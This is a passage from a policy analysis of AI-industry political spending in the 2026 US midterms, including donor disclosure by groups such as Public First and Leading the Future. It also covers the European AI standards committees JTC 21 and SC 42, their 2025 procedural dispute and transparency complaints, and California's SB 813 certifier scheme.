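Winning candidates do not always support the positions of the groups that backed them. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate for governor, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

All four Public First-backed Democrats whom Gage names won, but four of the five Republicans it backed lost. Public First's money may have helped some of the Democrats, but a national swing toward Democrats would produce the same pattern without it.

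### Separating the spending from the swing

The same problem affects the claim that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together defeated everyone they targeted. Nearly all their targets were Republicans, and almost anyone who spent against Republicans in close races finished on the winning side. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general-election money that backed winners. It was 100% for WinSenate and 91% for HMP, two of the largest Democratic super PACs, but only 3% for SLF PAC and 4% for CLF, their Republican counterparts.

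The two AI groups targeted ten different candidates between them. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of losing, and the results were independent, all ten would lose 35% of the time even without the spending. A national swing makes that outcome more likely because it hurts many candidates at once.

One target, Jimmy Gomez of California's 34th district, was a Democrat, so a swing to the Democrats does not explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance may have contributed to it, but he could also have lost over local issues.

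A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom no AI group targeted. Researchers would match them on the district's previous vote, the candidates' funds and polls taken before the groups began advertising. If targeted candidates did 9 points worse than their party had done in 2024, and comparable candidates did 8 points worse, the spending could have accounted for about 1 point. That estimate would be too high if the groups had picked candidates who were already in trouble for reasons the polls had missed.

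Ten races are too few to detect a small effect. If unexplained differences between races have a standard deviation of 5 points after matching, a comparison of the ten targets with 60 similar candidates would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points. Advertising that costs a few hundred thousand dollars probably has a much smaller effect. The groups could learn more by randomly choosing which neighbourhoods or households receive their advertisements and comparing the vote or survey answers in each group.

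Voters may also have turned against AI companies without much prompting. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This opposition helped anyone campaigning against the industry, but it makes the campaigns' effect harder to measure. Legislators may respond to the result anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects them to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

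### One network or several

Leicht's warning about relying on a few closely connected organisations applies to election money too. He argues that opponents can cancel out these organisations' spending with much less of their own. The race in New York's 12th district seems to fit. Leading the Future spent about half as much against Bores as Public First spent for him, and he lost, though he might have lost anyway.

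Leading the Future's difficulties may be better evidence for Leicht's argument. The group was large, visible and easy to describe as the industry's weapon, and its attack on Bores brought its opponents new donors. But its opposition to state AI laws was also unpopular, so a dozen smaller groups with the same position might have done just as badly in 2026.

Leicht also argues that politicians differ in whose help they will accept. A right-wing candidate may be interested in AI safety but refuse a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist may refuse help from a group funded by an AI company. Public First cannot easily overcome the populist's objection by creating another PAC, because its connection to Anthropic is well known. Guardrails Alliance might be able to, because it has no large corporate donors.

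Leicht also gives the case for consolidation and says it deserves to be taken seriously. The argument is that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology and cannot win without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should fund one coherent strategy that these allies support. The November results strengthen this case because Democrats now have majorities in both chambers. But the results also make the Senate's 60-vote threshold the main obstacle, which favours groups that can talk to Republicans.

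Leicht replies that extra money in one place soon achieves little. The first few million dollars can help a politician find a message on AI safety and keep to it under pressure. After that, the money goes into winning elections, and even $19 million, his figure for the New York race, did not decide the result. The earlier cost example also assumed diminishing returns, which is why several groups did better than one. The case for consolidation is stronger if only a very large campaign can frighten or protect a legislator.

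A more basic disagreement is whether opponents react to the organisation or to the policy. If Leading the Future would attack any candidate who wanted strict AI rules, dividing the money that supports those candidates among several groups would not protect them, and each group would be easier to outspend. Researchers could compare its spending against candidates backed by Public First with its spending against similar candidates backed by less familiar groups, but the 2026 elections offer few such cases. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

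As AI groups multiply, they can also weaken one another's influence. A Guardrails Alliance representative said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". If voters come to distrust money from all AI companies, a Public First endorsement could hurt a candidate. Some outsiders already group AI donors together. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts both Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders in the more than $180 million that it says AI companies, executives and investors gave to influence the midterms.

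### Donor secrecy

Public First is also open to attack because it hides some of its donors. Transformer calculated in the spring that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had barred the use of its money on federal elections, so undisclosed donors must have supplied that sum. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy alone had received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in one quarter.

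The practice is legal and common. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. The arrangement is awkward for a group that lists transparency among its main demands of AI companies, because someone with a financial interest in a particular AI law could be paying for the campaign and voters would have no way to find out.

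Transformer compared the two networks and found that Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed all their donors, but its affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, did not do the same. In October, The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The allegation seems to concern where the money went, unlike the complaint about Public First, which is about the source of its funds.

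Hidden donors also make the consolidation argument harder to judge, because Public First and a new group could look independent while relying on the same donor. Public First could reduce this uncertainty without a change in the law by asking its large donors for permission to publish their names.

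## Case studies of AI standards bodies

Standards committees write much of the detail for AI laws. In Europe, two committees have been working on many of the same subjects, and a dispute over procedure damaged their cooperation in October 2025. Advocates have also complained that large companies dominate the European committee and that the public can find out very little about it.

### The Commission's request

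In December 2022, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission drafted a request for standards to support it. According to ActuIA, the Commission addressed the draft to CEN and CENELEC and gave ETSI, the third European standards body, a lesser role. Governments, like companies, therefore choose among standards bodies. The Commission issued the final request, M/593, in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

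The work went to JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021. For each subject, JTC 21 could adopt a finished ISO/IEC standard, develop one jointly with SC 42, or write its own. Under its work plan, the committee was to use international texts wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time. The plan appears in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for people who want to follow the committee's work.

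ISO and CEN work together under one long-standing agreement, and IEC and CENELEC under another. In parallel development, one side leads the drafting, and members of both sides vote on the same text. If both approve it, it becomes an international and a European standard. National bodies in Europe must then withdraw their own standards on the subject, according to ANSI, so one joint text can replace many national ones. The European Commission still has to check that the text meets the law's requirements before citing it.

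The choice of lead committee matters because that committee prepares the drafts. American experts can shape a draft in SC 42 through their national body, but that body has no vote in JTC 21.

### Different ideas of risk

JTC 21 began separating its work from SC 42's well before the dispute. By September 2024, it had declined to develop two important standards with SC 42, one on risk management and the other on trustworthiness, because of "the specificities of the European context".

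ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a company sells recruitment software that rejects good applicants because of their age, it may still meet its objectives as long as no customer complains, but the applicants lose jobs. ISO/IEC 42001 also tells companies to assess effects on individuals, so the two may differ less in practice than in their definitions. Even so, the European Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act, and ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the Act's standard on quality management.

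JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 for that purpose. It also voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If the adoption goes through, the committee will have issued two standards on managing AI. They would serve somewhat different companies, since a company with no high-risk systems has little need for EN 18286.

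### The October 2025 measures

The European standards were late, partly because so many people wanted to influence them. Experts sent more than 1,300 comments on the risk management draft and more than 1,100 on the quality management draft. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, consensus takes time and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Its officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

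On 30 September, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. In mid-October, the boards adopted measures that CEN and CENELEC (2025) called "exceptional and temporary".

A draft European standard normally goes through an Enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote. The national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the revised text. To shorten this process, the boards allowed a draft that won its Enquiry vote to go straight to publication. They also told JTC 21 to have a small number of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the usual working groups saw them again.

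Leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that committee members had warned of serious unintended consequences. The new procedure kept some checks, since the working groups could still comment and the national bodies still voted in the Enquiry.

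The plan for handling public comments was more worrying. CEN and CENELEC said that if they skipped the Formal Vote, they would address comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that found a serious flaw might then have to wait for the second edition while companies relied on the first. JTC 21's later calendar did include time for resolving comments, so the bodies may not have deferred them all.

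There is little evidence that the small drafting groups helped. EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to be published, but its working group had unanimously agreed on a draft by 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting. Skipping the Formal Vote could still have saved time. Most of the other requested standards were still drafts nine months later.

The committee also has less reason to hurry now. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026 according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, giving the committee another 16 months for most systems. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under that proposal, anyone who could slow down JTC 21 could have delayed the law until those dates at the latest.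 Legislators instead made both dates fixed, so slowing JTC 21 no longer automatically delays the law, though companies may still hope that missing standards will lead to another postponement.

### The refusal by ISO and IEC

The international bodies reacted quickly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 27 October, in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, that SC 42 had decided not to work in parallel with the Europeans on two standards needed for the AI Act. The United States and others opposed letting CEN lead. Their objection makes sense because, if CEN led under the October measures, a small European group might write most of a text that would also become an international standard.

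In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy*, Peter Brown of the law firm Venable complains that European national bodies get "two bites at the cherry" because they vote in both the international and the European committees. Other countries vote only in the international ones, although their companies also sell products in Europe.

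Brown describes the voting rules correctly, but they may be less unfair than they sound, because a harmonised standard supports an EU law and foreign companies have no vote on EU laws either. Their stronger argument is that needlessly different European requirements would create extra work for companies everywhere.

Projects that ISO and IEC already led continued despite the refusal. They included standards on logging (keeping records of what an AI system does), the evaluation of language software and the robustness of neural networks. JTC 21 had also recently joined an ISO-led project on functional safety. This suggests that SC 42's members objected more to European leadership than to cooperation.

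The table combines ETUC's reports from late 2025 with Portail Qualité's list from July 2026.

| Subject | Who leads | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | JTC 21 alone | Enquiry open | Published |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | JTC 21 alone | Over 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions | Draft |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | JTC 21 alone | Working draft expected | Draft |
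| Datasets (prEN 18284) | JTC 21 alone | Working draft expected, more contributions needed | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | JTC 21 alone | Rewriting after Commission review | Draft |
| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | SC 42, jointly with JTC 21 | Ballot open | Draft |
| Evaluating language software (ISO/IEC 23282) | SC 42, jointly with JTC 21 | Committee consultation | Draft |

None of the main European drafts on the July list had an ISO/IEC number, so there is no sign that SC 42 had reversed its refusal to take them on as joint projects. It is hard to estimate how much harm the refusal did because JTC 21 had already chosen to write some of these standards alone. The joint logging and language standards were also unfinished, so joint development was not obviously faster. To measure the harm, researchers could look for experts who stopped contributing to one committee after October 2025,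 or for requirements that began to differ in later drafts.

Even on logging, the two committees have not settled on a single text. The vote on the joint standard opened in November 2025, a month after the refusal, and closed in February 2026. Meanwhile, JTC 21 was writing its own requirements on logging as part of a draft that also covered transparency and human oversight. By July, it had split that draft into three documents, one of which covered only logging.

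The two logging standards may be compatible. ETUC describes the joint standard as covering common capabilities and a model for recording events, while the European one is meant to support a particular article of the AI Act. A company would benefit from both if a system built to the joint standard needed only small additions to meet the European one. If it needed a different set of records, the joint project would have saved much less work.

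### Who sits on the European committee

The AI Act uses standards to protect fundamental rights as well as product safety, so it matters who writes them. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that this might appear to be a new challenge. It said it had asked CEN and CENELEC to make the process inclusive and find experts in fundamental rights.

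Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission disputes this, citing a 2025 survey of JTC 21 in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia, though it says it has no official figures. The number of "independents" should be interpreted with care, because a self-employed consultant may have clients in the industry.

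The campaigners and the Commission could both be right, since a group can supply most of the experts without doing most of the work. Suppose 45 of 100 experts come from industry and each attend four meetings a month, while the other 55 each attend one. Industry would then account for 180 of 235 attendances, or 77%. A survey that only counted experts would not show this, so records of attendance and accepted comments would be much more informative.

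Four organisations have a recognised role representing groups that standards committees might otherwise neglect. EU funding covers most of their costs. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives annual averages for all their standards work, on AI and other subjects.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
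| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These groups have some influence. Leading a working group gives SBS a say in how the committee handles some of its most important drafts, though small AI companies may want lighter rules for the same reasons as large ones. Other non-profits also take part, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies that submitted documents on human oversight and risk management in 2024.

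The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has much less formal power than the national standards bodies. They cast the votes, so ETUC would have to persuade them country by country. In a presentation published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC said it did not have the 34 experts it would need to place one in each national body. Split across those countries, its annual EU grant would come to about €10,800 each. ETUC can also issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it rarely uses this right, which it says has "limited teeth".

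A multinational company may be able to join several national delegations through its subsidiaries. Publishing experts' affiliations would show how often this happens, but the committee's online platform currently lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

### Following two committees at once

SC 42 held a plenary meeting in Sydney in October 2025, and JTC 21 held one in Copenhagen a month later. ETUC, ANEC, SBS and several other non-profits attended the Copenhagen meeting, for which about 200 people had registered. ETUC reported that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend in Sydney, so they relied on the meeting's documents. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations find it difficult to contribute to international standards, partly because of the cost.

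A plenary is only part of a committee's work, and advocates can contribute to drafts online or through national bodies. But the comparison fits Cihon and colleagues' point that only the richest participants can follow every forum. A small advocacy group may have to choose a committee before knowing which one will write the most important text.

Parallel development led by ISO and IEC reduces duplication for companies, but it moves drafting to a committee where European consumer groups and unions have a weaker presence. These groups may therefore have good reason to prefer a separate European standard, which they have a better chance of influencing, even though it adds to companies' paperwork.

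More funding could ease the trade-off, though travel grants would not solve the voting problem. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU and represents employers, workers and other groups, calls for money and simpler access for unions, civil society and small companies. To test whether money is the main obstacle, the EU could pay for some groups to attend both committees and compare how many of their comments each committee accepts.

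### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates how EU institutions behave.

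Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argued that the process of making the standards should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

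The Commission answered in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It said releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which bar members with conflicts of interest. Those rules would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

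The point about expertise is reasonable, but it does not justify refusing to publish affiliations, because a company's engineer could take part and still say whom they work for. The Commission's claim that it does not hold the documents is less convincing because its staff attend the meetings and some can log in to the committee's platform. Its argument about commercial interests is stronger for draft texts, which CEN and CENELEC's members will later sell, than for a list of names.

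In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply but noted that the court had not decided whether the public should see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal power to demand more openness. The European Ombudsman followed this in late November with a formal request to the Commission. An Ombudsman cannot force an institution to comply, so the request does not by itself change practice.

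Greater openness would help researchers as well as campaigners. With dated drafts, comments and affiliations, researchers could trace a requirement to the expert who proposed it and see which objections the committee rejected. But experts may speak less freely or concede less readily if their employers and competitors can read what they said. Publishing affiliations immediately but delaying the minutes would reduce that problem.

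### Promises to reduce overlap

In a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, representatives of several standards bodies stressed the need to cooperate and reduce overlap. They also promoted a summit in Seoul, where ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement on AI standards in December 2025. Such a statement makes cooperation easier to justify, but bodies that sign it can still write competing standards.

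ISO, IEC and ITU had already been sharing information about new work. In October, ISO (2025) prepared a list of new projects with each one's title, committee and stage, which could help IEC or ITU notice a clash early. If one body dropped a project or merged it with another's after reading the list, that would be evidence that the list worked.

By 2024, JTC 21 had concluded that it did not need its own document on measuring the accuracy of some AI systems, because SC 42 was about to update one that covered the subject. Reaching that decision required only experts who knew what the other committee was doing. JTC 21 also has a group that looks for gaps and contradictions between its own working groups' drafts, so having a single committee does not prevent overlap.

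Governments have also merged some of their AI work. In July 2024, the Global Partnership on AI combined with the OECD's AI programme under a shared membership of 44 countries, so governments no longer had to run two separate programmes. The effect on policy is less clear. The merger would have reduced duplication if it ended similar reports or meetings, but it could also have removed a second opinion that some officials found useful.

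The international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024. Its members, from nine countries and the EU, remained separate but began running joint tests of AI models. If several institutes test the same model and get different results, they can find out whether their methods caused the difference. This repetition is useful and could provide the evidence that testing standards need, but it does not settle which standards body should write them.

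### California's SB 813

California took a different approach to private standards with SB 813, signed in September 2026. The 2025 version offered developers a liability shield and allowed several private organisations to qualify as certifiers.

The state's attorney general would approve each organisation for a limited period and could withdraw approval if, for example, the organisation lost its independence from the AI industry. Legislators amended the bill before it passed, so the final law may differ from this original design.

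That design let developers choose the most lenient approved organisation, as the forum-shopping model predicts they would. The EU's system leaves less room for this because the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. California's original plan focused on approving organisations, each of which could then apply its own methods to many systems.

Records of refusals would be the best early test of whether developers look for lenient certifiers. If one organisation refuses to certify a system and another soon certifies it unchanged, the state should compare their methods. The second organisation may have corrected a mistake, but if this happens repeatedly, the state would have good reason to review its approval of that organisation.
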